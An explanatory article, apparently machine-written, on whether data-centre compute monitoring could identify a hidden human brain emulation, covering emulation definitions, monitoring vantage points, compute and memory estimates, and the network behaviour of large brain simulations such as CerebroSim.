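# Whether compute monitoring could distinguish a running brain emulation from other workloads

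## What would a monitor be looking for, and what could it see?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. The program would reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail, as well as the person's behaviour. Compute monitoring means working out what large computers are doing. Most of its tools come from proposals to govern artificial intelligence: identity checks on people who rent machines, readings of power and memory use, and functions built into chips.

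Compute monitoring would become relevant to brain emulation if a law ever forbade running a person's emulation without that person's consent. Enforcing the ban would require finding the unlawful runs. Each would be one job among many in a data centre, and whoever started it would have good reason not to declare it.

Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, so nobody has tested a monitor on one. Any claim about detecting an emulation is an extrapolation from measurements of how large brain simulations behave on supercomputers and how well outside observers can recognise other workloads, mainly AI training.

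### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual definitions of simulation and emulation, which go back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the outputs of its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

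Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it is still a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Conversation is therefore weak evidence for enforcement, because a chatbot imitating a person and an emulation of that person might chat in much the same way even though they work differently inside.

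Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same survey, list what a model needs before it counts as a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate map of the connections, down to individual synapses (a connectome), constrains it.
- It represents different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", single units without internal geometry.
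- It works at the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal.

A model that meets the list's criteria is only a candidate, since the list sets no standard for how faithfully the model must match the brain. The editions also define "whole brain" differently. The threshold is 90% of the neurons in the report, and 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the web edition. A statute that used either threshold would not cover a run that left out slightly more of the brain.

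Neuroscientists also use "brain simulation" more broadly, for any program that models neurons and synapses at scale, and the phrase has that sense from here on. The wiring in such a program can be generated statistically instead of copied from a particular brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the human count, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They took the large-scale layout from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve single synapses, and their software regenerates synapses by a deterministic rule during the run instead of reading them from a measured map. The model therefore fails the connectome criterion despite its scale, because its synaptic connections do not reproduce those of any particular person.

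No human emulation exists, and the measurements needed to build one barely exist. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. Nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution, according to the survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), which names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* forecast that human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and guessed that it would occupy something like an entire data centre.

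Whether a workload is a brain emulation depends heavily on what is inside the program, as a recent case shows. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and published a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?", 2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, criticises the claim in detail. The map is real, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. To explain how a map becomes a running model, the article uses one that Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024. Only the wiring and the number of contacts in that model come from the map. Machine learning predicted the chemical type of each synapse from images, and every neuron has the same firing threshold, time constants and membrane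 resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

Such a model meets the minimal criteria for neurons, connectome and spikes, but whether it represents different cell types is debatable. (Philip Shiu, first author of the fly model, also co-authored the survey that set the criteria, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon Systems.) A monitor would have to examine the model itself to judge whether it meets the criteria, and power and network readings would not help.

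### How a large computation spreads over machines

A data centre holds many computers, called nodes, each with its own processors and memory. Some nodes also contain accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for large parallel calculations. When a job is too big for one node, the programmer splits it across a cluster, a group of nodes joined by a fast network.

For a brain model, the pieces are groups of neurons. Each node holds in memory the state of its neurons and the data it needs about their synapses. The program advances in small steps of simulated time. At each step, the processors update the neurons and work out which have fired. Messages then go over the network to the nodes that hold the receiving neurons, and those nodes add the new signals. The run leaves physical traces in power draw, heat, memory use and network traffic. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity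 and the bandwidth of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale, so processing speed may not be what limits the run.

FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computation uses, while FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Feng and colleagues report a sustained rate of 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 24.44 million billion operations a second. A day at that rate would total about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

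A machine's peak rate can also be much higher than the rate a workload achieves. Each LineShine node has a peak of about 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so the 18,432 nodes in the run had a combined peak about ninety times the rate the brain model achieved. Anyone who estimated the run's total arithmetic by multiplying that peak by the run time would have overestimated it by the same factor.

An emulation running at half the speed of a living brain needs half the FLOP/s, but the same number of FLOP for each simulated hour. A slow run could therefore stay below a threshold set in FLOP/s but eventually exceed one set in total FLOP. The survey's web edition gives a rough estimate of 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human-scale run, but nobody has been able to check it against an actual emulation.

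### Four vantage points

**Billing and account records.** *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, surveys what cloud providers already collect, using privacy policies, public data and interviews with commercial providers. A provider normally knows a customer's name, billing address, card details, IP addresses and access times, though a determined customer can fake much of this. It also knows what hardware the customer requested and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify because the provider supplies it. Multiplying hardware by hours gives an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done, but doesn't show what the computing was for.

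**Telemetry from the hardware.** Accelerators report their own power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program on each node to stream these readings to a central dashboard, where operators can spot overheating and failing parts. The program is read-only and collects machine telemetry and state data, so it would show a brain emulation's load over time but not its contents. Heim and colleagues found that some cloud providers already gather readings at this level, and judged that customers could reshape their jobs to make the readings misleading, probably with some loss of performance.

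**The facility's power and network.** A data centre's operator can meter the electricity going into a cluster and the traffic between its nodes, and providers routinely do so to keep the service running properly. EU rules also oblige data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report their energy consumption and their incoming and outgoing data traffic, as Heim and colleagues note. These site-wide totals can show that a large facility exists, but they are far too coarse to isolate one job in it.

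**Attestation by the chip** is a signed statement that the hardware produces about its own state or the code it is running. In NVIDIA's service, the GPU supplies measurements of itself, signed with certificates stored on the device. A remote NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it does not identify the program the chip is running. The check works on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper chips that the telemetry also covers. More ambitious designs would let a customer prove facts about the program itself, but they need further development.

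None of the four includes the code or the data, and in an emulation the data would be the person. Providers typically cannot inspect or retain code or data, by design, because businesses would not rent machines from a company that read their files.

### Tenants and owners

How useful these vantage points are depends on who is running the job. If a tenant is renting the machines, the provider controls access to the hardware, has its own meters and invoices, and can cut the tenant off if the readings look wrong. Tenants can lie about who they are, disguise the load, or split the work among several providers, but they cannot stop a provider from counting the machines and hours they use.

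An owner controls the machines and decides who receives their telemetry, and there may be no invoice. NVIDIA describes its monitoring software as opt-in and customer-installed, so an owner with something to hide would not install it. An outsider is left with the electricity supply, purchase records for the chips, inspections, and whatever attestation the owner agrees to or the law compels. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover firms that supply computing to themselves, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal, but those duties would not provide independent evidence of what the company runs.

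Owners matter here because some leading AI firms run their own data centres. The Shenzhen brain simulation also had an insider, since the CerebroSim paper's corresponding author works at the supercomputing centre that hosts LineShine. A state laboratory or large company running an emulation would be in the same position.

### Noticing, naming and identifying

"Detecting an emulation" runs together three tasks of very different difficulty.

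A monitor could detect a large run mostly by adding up the compute it uses, without knowing what the job is. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting and judge it feasible with data that providers already have.

Workload classification means using a machine's power draw, memory use and network traffic to infer what type of job it is running, such as training an AI model, forecasting weather or simulating a network of neurons. The same paper describes this as likely feasible for large-scale AI training and inference (running a finished model), and experimental classifiers have done well on the jobs their developers chose. Extending this conclusion to brain emulation is extrapolation, because classifiers have no examples of it to learn from.

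To show that a job is emulating a particular person, a monitor would have to establish where the connections in the model came from. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick says in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* that "a digital twin brain is more than a large-scale simulation of the brain" because it represents a specific individual. The information linking the model to that individual is in the job's data. Heim and colleagues put questions about a job's specific code or data in a separate category, "detailed workload verification", and judged in 2024 that this was not possible without direct access to the customer's code or data. Checking for consent would also require someone to look for a signed document, since no instrument measures it.

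In an earlier argument for monitoring digital minds, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent for avoiding suffering in digital systems. Developers could create an advanced digital system only if a series of small replacements, each preserving the fine-grained functional organisation, could lead from a normally functioning human to that system. Saad and Bradley argue that such a system's experiences are like those of the human, and that one can infer them from its functional states. The developers would then monitor those states and keep the system out of any that mark suffering. Saad and Bradley think that whole brain emulation fits the scheme especially well. But the developers in this scheme already know what the system is and have access to its internal states. The scheme offers no method for finding an emulation that somebody has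 hidden.

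## How much computing would a human brain emulation need?

The size of run a monitor should look for depends on how much biological detail an emulation has to keep, and nobody knows how much is enough. Some published estimates for a human brain are as low as 10¹² operations a second, a small fraction of what one modern accelerator can do. A program that tracked individual molecules would need about 10⁴³ operations a second.

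All of these figures are extrapolations. Most multiply the number of parts in a brain by an assumed amount of computation for updating each part. The chip specifications are manufacturers' nominal figures. The measurements below concern past hardware trends and a few brain simulations that people have run.

### Estimates by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ranks possible emulations by level of detail, from coarse models of brain regions down to quantum states. It estimates the computing each level needs by multiplying the number of things the program tracks, the number of operations each one takes per update, and the number of updates per second.

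A spiking neural network treats each neuron as a unit that sends and receives spikes. For this kind of model, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update. They give a total of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but those inputs multiply to 10¹⁹.

Detailed electrophysiology cuts every neuron into short segments, called compartments, and calculates the voltages and currents in each. With 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 FLOP per compartment and 10,000 updates a second, the total is 10²² FLOP/s. (The roadmap's table gives the 1,000 FLOP as a cost per millisecond. Read literally, that makes the total 10²¹.)

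A model of metabolism also follows about 100 kinds of small molecule in each of 10¹⁶ compartments, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

These three levels matter most because the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap found them the most plausible, according to AI Impacts (2015), a research group that collects such estimates. The Future of Humanity Institute later modelled when emulation might arrive and, citing the workshop's consensus, put the average required level near detailed electrophysiology. Even among the levels the experts favoured, the computing required differs by a factor of ten million.

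As an emulation becomes more detailed, the memory it needs at first grows much more slowly than the arithmetic it requires. Sandberg and Bostrom give the spiking network 8 bytes per connection, or 8,000 terabytes (TB). By their printed figures, simulating electrophysiology takes ten thousand times as much arithmetic but only a quarter more memory, 10,000 TB. Simulating metabolism as well takes a million TB.

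The last row of the roadmap's list of brain estimates gives a memory requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, which is wrong. The row's inputs are 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron, and 14 one-byte values per compartment, which give a total of 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect figure as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

### What one neuron costs

The computing required to simulate a single neuron depends on the equations a modeller chooses. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the common models by the FLOP needed to simulate one millisecond of activity, drawing on a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich and later work.

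The leaky integrate-and-fire model is among the simplest neuron models. It tracks one quantity, a voltage that rises with each input and leaks away in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Izhikevich's model adds a second quantity for recovery, which lets it reproduce bursts and other patterns that the simpler model does not produce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the sodium, potassium and leak currents that produce a spike, so it also reproduces the spike's shape. A multi-compartment model runs such equations separately for different parts of the cell and links the parts, because the branches that receive signals (dendrites) do some processing of their own.

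Multiplying each figure for FLOP per neuron per millisecond by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons gives the FLOP per second needed to simulate all of a brain's neurons in real time. The table uses 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, a figure Sandberg and Bostrom cite from Izhikevich, and leaves out the small amount of extra computation needed to link compartments.

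| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond, one neuron | FLOP/s, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, coarse time steps | 10–40 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | about 1,200 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | about 6,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | about 12 million | 1 × 10²¹ |

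These compute estimates are less certain than they look in the table. The Izhikevich model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond if the modeller wants more accuracy or smaller time steps. Neuroscientists also disagree about how many compartments matter. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations, but note that a highly detailed model could need hundreds.

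The table also leaves out synapses, which outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one. Zanichelli and colleagues say that synapses often account for most of the computing, and that far fewer studies have measured how much computing a synapse model requires.

### From worms to humans

The hardware chapter of the 2025 survey uses two scenarios, each pairing a neuron model with a synapse model. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, with synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with recent use. Zanichelli and colleagues count the operations and state variables in each model and scale the counts up to four organisms.

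They estimate that a modern GPU could run the whole nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, or the brain of a fruit fly. According to the survey's web edition, a mouse brain would need about 1 to 2 TB of memory and 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, and a human brain would need roughly a thousand times as much, at 1 to 3 petabytes (PB) and 10 exaFLOP/s.

Maximilian Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), converts the estimates into about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain, with each neuron modeled as simply as possible. Schons led the 2025 survey, so his essay isn't an independent check. He estimates that a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations a second, which comes to 0.09 to 0.9 exaFLOP/s for a human brain. A footnote in the essay gives 10 exaFLOP/s, more than ten times as much, and he doesn't explain the difference.

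Synapses could account for a total of that size. The usual time-based programs update every neuron and synapse at each step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that means 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second of brain time. At 10 FLOP per update, running in real time would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 10 exaFLOP/s.

An emulation could need more computing than either scenario assumes. Both leave out glial cells (brain cells that aren't neurons) and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. They also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulation couldn't learn or form new lasting memories. An emulation that could hold a conversation or do a job would probably need more computing.

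The computing requirement could also be much lower. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Since most synapses are silent at any given moment, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the total arithmetic by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with frequent firing, where tracking events itself takes substantial computation. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this way because their voltages change continuously.

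### Matching a brain's abilities is a different target

Joseph Carlsmith gives a much lower estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

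He summarises the derivation in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. It starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He then allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing when each of about 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range. He argues that learning plausibly fits within that range too.

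Most of the difference between Carlsmith's central figure and the survey's 10 exaFLOP/s comes from how often a program updates each synapse. A time-based program updates each one 10,000 times a second. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, Carlsmith counts only one event per synapse per second. With 10¹⁴ synapses and 10 FLOP per event, his method gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10,000 times less than the survey's figure. Carlsmith lists counting time steps instead of spikes among the reasons the true number could be higher.

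But he estimates how much computing would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software, rather than how much an emulation would need. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build a new one, which has to cross the river but doesn't have to copy the old bridge. Open Philanthropy's summary states that the AI system's internal dynamics need not otherwise resemble the brain's.

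An emulation must have that similarity by definition, so it cannot use some of Carlsmith's possible savings in computing. One of his reasons for expecting lower requirements is that neurons are noisy and redundant, so modelling each one might be unnecessary. An engineer who only wanted to reproduce the brain's abilities could replace a thousand neurons with a simpler function that did the same job and needed less computing. Someone emulating a particular person would need good evidence that the function preserved what mattered about those neurons, and a program that made such replacements widely would fail the survey's requirement to cover approximately all neurons.

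Carlsmith's range is still useful here because his main method works from individual neurons and synapses. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is roughly what an efficient, event-driven network of very simple neurons would need. It is a reasonable low estimate for an emulation if neurons that simple turn out to be good enough.

### Storing the synapses

Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, but he warns that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling.

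Sandberg and Bostrom assign 8 bytes to each synapse, 4 for where the connection goes and 4 for its current state. At that size, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 800 TB. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory according to its datasheet, so storing the synapses alone would take 10,000 H100s.

The H100 has a nominal speed of 989 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or almost 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough to do the arithmetic of a human brain, but the chip's memory could hold data for only one ten-thousandth of the synapses.

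The nominal speed is also a best case, because it applies to multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI training. NVIDIA's *H100 Tensor Core GPU* page suggests this by quoting a similar speed for "single-precision matrix-multiply operations". NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A brain model that couldn't use the matrix hardware would need about 15 chips, still far fewer than 10,000.

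The chips must read the synapses as well as store them. If neurons fire once a second on average, an event-driven program reads each synapse about once a second and moves 800 TB/s. An H100 can read 3.35 TB/s from its memory, so reading the synapses at this rate takes about 240 chips. The 10,000 chips that store the synapses have about forty times the bandwidth needed.

All of these numbers scale in simple proportion:

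- At 4 bytes per synapse the example needs 5,000 H100s, and at 16 bytes it needs 20,000. An estimate by John Fiala, which the roadmap lists, uses 16 bytes: 6 to identify the synapse, 9 to identify the two neurons it joins, and 1 for its state.
- With 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, 8 bytes each comes to 8,000 TB and 100,000 H100s.
- At a mean firing rate of 0.1 Hz, the reading takes the bandwidth of 24 chips, and at 10 Hz it takes about 2,400.

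Memory capacity determines the number of chips in all these cases. An H100 can read its entire memory about 42 times a second, so bandwidth would become the tighter limit only if the average neuron fired more than 42 times a second, far above Carlsmith's range for firing rates.

A time-based program that reads every synapse at every step must read the whole memory 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Chips that can read their whole memory 42 times a second would run it about 240 times slower than real time, however fast their arithmetic was.

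### What real programs use

Eight bytes is probably an underestimate, partly because a 4-byte address can distinguish only about 4.3 billion neurons. A program for 86 billion neurons would need longer addresses or local numbering within each machine.

Programs that people have run fit fewer synapses on each GPU than the 8-byte example, which puts 10 billion on an H100. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier human-scale simulation, the Digital Brain, that spread 47.8 trillion synapses over 14,012 GPUs, or about 3.4 billion on each. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a network on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy with 225,000 neurons per GPU and 11,250 incoming connections per neuron, or about 2.5 billion synapses per GPU. GPU memory limited the size of that network. At these two densities, 10¹⁴ synapses would take roughly 29,000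 or 40,000 GPUs, though the comparison is loose because the chips weren't H100s.

Bookkeeping accounts for part of the difference, and it can grow with the size of the network. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a simulator in which every process keeps an index of all the neurons in the network, including those on other machines. Without changes, this index would take about 641 gibibytes per process for 86 billion neurons at 8 bytes each, not counting the memory needed for synapses. That is more than eight times the memory of an H100.

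A simulation can avoid storing synapses by regenerating the connections whenever the program needs them. In 2005 Izhikevich used this method to run a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. It works when a rule produces the wiring, as in the Shenzhen simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "rather ill suited for brain emulation", since an emulation has to store the wiring of a particular brain. Compression might shrink that data, but nobody knows by how much.

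### Why arithmetic is not the bottleneck

The worked example shows why memory capacity is a bottleneck for large brain models. The other bottleneck that Zanichelli and colleagues name is the links between chips. The argument for it, like the argument for memory bandwidth, is that a brain model does little arithmetic with each piece of data it fetches.

An H100 can do about 295 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Carlsmith estimates that a spike arriving at a synapse requires 1 to 100 operations, and the program has to fetch about 8 bytes to do them. That is at most 12 or 13 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 95% of the time, and faster arithmetic wouldn't speed up the program.

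The links between chips also cause delay. Michael Andregg (2023), who founded an optical computing company, said in a workshop talk on the computing needs of human emulation that estimates often overlook communication. In the worked example, 86 billion neurons fire at 1 Hz, and each spike goes to about 1,160 synapses. If the program scattered the neurons at random over 10,000 chips, each spike would have to reach about 1,100 of them. At an assumed 8 bytes per message, the network would carry roughly 750 TB/s, nearly as much as the memory does. Grouping neurons that share many connections, so that each spike went to only ten chips, would cut the traffic to about 7 TB/s.

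Andregg put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, networking would cost about $60 million for the random layout and about $500,000 for the careful one. The actual cost could fall anywhere in between, because how well an emulation could be laid out depends on the wiring of the person's brain.

Adding bandwidth is easier than reducing delay. To run in real time with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a program has to complete 10,000 steps a second, and a chip that is still waiting for spikes can't safely start the next step. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory bandwidth and interconnect delay to be key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it examined, especially in large networks with many inputs per neuron.

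The simulator with the oversized index gives a small measured example of coordination overhead. Its developers enlarged the network as they added machines, so that each machine kept roughly the same amount of neuron and synapse work. Going from 3 machines to 30 still raised the longest simulation time from 237 to 667 seconds. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* reports one run at each size, on ordinary processor cores, so the results show that coordination adds time, but not how much it would add on a large GPU cluster.

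### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the "memory wall", and it affects AI as well. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to increases of about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the coming decade of AI hardware, describes the memory wall as a perennial challenge and adds that communication and coordination overhead dominates once a model runs across many chips.

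Memory capacity has also lagged behind computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004, which had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 TB of memory, with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 PB. Speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. El Capitan could still hold the 800 TB of the worked example more than six times over.

NVIDIA's current generation, Rubin, doesn't fit the trend neatly. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and reads it at 22 TB/s, according to Wccftech, a hardware news site. NVIDIA's specifications for a site with 40,000 of these chips imply about 4 petaFLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin has 3.6 times the H100's memory, about 4 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed and 6.6 times its memory bandwidth.

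Much of Rubin's extra arithmetic speed is in NVFP4, a low-precision number format for AI, in which each chip reaches 50 petaFLOP/s. Arithmetic speed in that format is still growing faster than memory bandwidth. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that it rose 3.5- to 5-fold over the previous generation, while bandwidth rose 2.8-fold. Nobody has shown that an emulation could work at such low precision. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic and 32-bit state variables, and for a program like that, Rubin has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H100 had.

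### More detail changes the limit

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded nearly the opposite of the 2025 survey. They expected large computers to be able to store a multi-compartment model of every neuron within the foreseeable future, and thought running it in real time was the more serious problem.

The disagreement is largely about how detailed the emulation must be. A cluster running a spiking network model runs out of memory long before it runs out of nominal arithmetic capacity. For an electrophysiological model, 125,000 H100s could hold the state, but the arithmetic would take ten million. Bandwidth would be a tighter limit still, because reading 10,000 TB of state 10,000 times a second would take about 30 million chips, unless the fast memory inside each processor could handle much of the traffic. A model of metabolism needs about 1,000 operations per byte at each update, which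 makes arithmetic the main limit. The survey's finding therefore holds for the simpler models that today's hardware could run, but shouldn't be generalized to every possible emulation.

The table below converts the estimates into numbers of chips, assuming that an H100 has 80 GB of memory and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that a Rubin GPU has 288 GB and performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The last column gives the larger of the two Rubin counts, for memory and for arithmetic. The counts assume the emulation runs as fast as a biological brain, and they ignore bandwidth, communication and bookkeeping, so a real program would need more chips. A slower emulation would need less arithmetic per second but the same amount of memory.

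For comparison, NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU site draws 100 megawatts, has 12 PB of memory and can perform 160 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. By these figures, it could run a spiking-network emulation under any of the estimates. It could also store the electrophysiology model, but it has only about a sixtieth of the computing speed needed to run it in real time.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory | H100s for memory | H100s for arithmetic | Rubin GPUs |
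|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching task performance, not an emulation (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | not estimated | – | 1–100 | 1–25, arithmetic only |
| Simple event-driven network, 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bytes (worked example) | about 10¹⁵ | 0.8 PB | 10,000 | 1 | 2,800 |
| Human-scale estimate, 2025 survey (Zanichelli and colleagues) | about 10¹⁹ | 1–3 PB | 12,500–37,500 | 10,000 | 3,500–10,400 |
| Spiking network, 10¹⁵ synapses (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸, or 10¹⁹ from their inputs | 8 PB | 100,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 28,000 |
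| Detailed electrophysiology (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 10 PB | 125,000 | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 1,000 PB | 12.5 million | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |

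## What does a large brain simulation look like from outside the program?

A human-scale brain model would fill thousands of accelerators, as a large AI job does. To tell the two apart without reading any data, a monitor would have to use differences in how they use processors, memory and the network. The best evidence comes from three large brain simulations, none of them an emulation, with published speeds or machine sizes and, in one case, detailed traffic statistics. Accounts of these runs focus on speed, so the statements below about power draw are inferences from how the programs work.

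### One step of simulated time

Most large simulators advance in small, fixed steps of simulated time. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster communication in these simulators, divides each step into computing the neurons' states and propagating the spikes. Propagation has several parts, each of which loads the hardware differently.

At the start of each step, the processor reads each neuron's state from memory, adds the current that has arrived from other neurons, applies the model's equations and checks whether the voltage has reached the threshold. Neurons of the same type need the same calculation, so GPUs and other parallel processors do these updates well. Updating the neurons sends no data over the network.

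The program then collects the spikes. Most neurons are silent in any one step. If the average neuron fires seven times a second, only about 600 million out of 86 billion fire in a given millisecond. For each neuron that fires, the program looks up which processes hold its targets, where a process is a running copy of the program that simulates its own share of the neurons. These lookups require many scattered reads from memory and almost no arithmetic.

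Next, the spikes cross the network. A message can be very short because the receiving process already stores the wiring. In the GPU version of NEST, a widely used simulator, each process keeps a stand-in for every remote neuron that connects to one of its own. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* explains that the sender transmits only the stand-in's position in a shared list. The sender does this once for each receiving process, however many synapses the spike will reach there.

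The receiver does the heavy work when it delivers the spike. It finds all the firing neuron's synapses and adds a signal to each target. Feng and colleagues, who built CerebroSim, note that these synapses can be stored together in memory while their targets are scattered across it. Each access involves little arithmetic, so delivery speed depends mainly on the memory.

Processes that finish a step early usually sit idle until the slowest one finishes, because they need its spikes for the next step. According to *OACM*, processes wait often and send many small packets that waste network bandwidth.

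### What CerebroSim sent over the network

The CerebroSim run on LineShine has the most detailed traffic figures. It used 18,432 nodes with 16 processes on each, or 294,912 processes in all. When a process broadcast its spikes, the message averaged 357 bytes and went to about 19,000 other processes, roughly 6% of the total.

Individual processes differed widely from these averages. Messages ranged from empty to 53,320 bytes, and the number of recipients ranged from 224 to 91,856. Processes that simulate brain regions with higher firing rates and denser connections handle much more communication than others.

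Network links get close to full speed only when packets are several kilobytes long, often 4 to 8 kilobytes. Feng and colleagues estimate that 357-byte packets would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth.

CerebroSim therefore arranges the processes in a virtual network and passes spikes through it in hops, bundling those with the same next stop instead of sending each message separately. The layout that worked best was a three-dimensional grid called a HyperX, in which each process links directly to every other process in its row along each dimension. If such a grid covered all the processes and had equal sides, each process would have about 200 direct partners instead of 19,000, a figure inferred from the design. Someone monitoring the cables would in any case see fewer and larger packets than the 357-byte average suggests.

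The program also takes advantage of the time signals take to travel through the simulated brain, which is 75.7 steps on average. Only the spikes due in the current step are urgent, so the software sends others early when the network has room. Much of the traffic then flows while the processors are computing, so an observer would see less of a stop-and-go pattern. The main loop took only about a tenth longer on 18,432 nodes than on 144 nodes with a proportionally smaller model.

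### Busy processors, little arithmetic

CerebroSim ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, only about 1.1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. Computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds at every machine size tested, far longer than the program spent waiting for the network. Much of the time counted as computation was spent fetching data, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the processors were idle the other 99% of the time.

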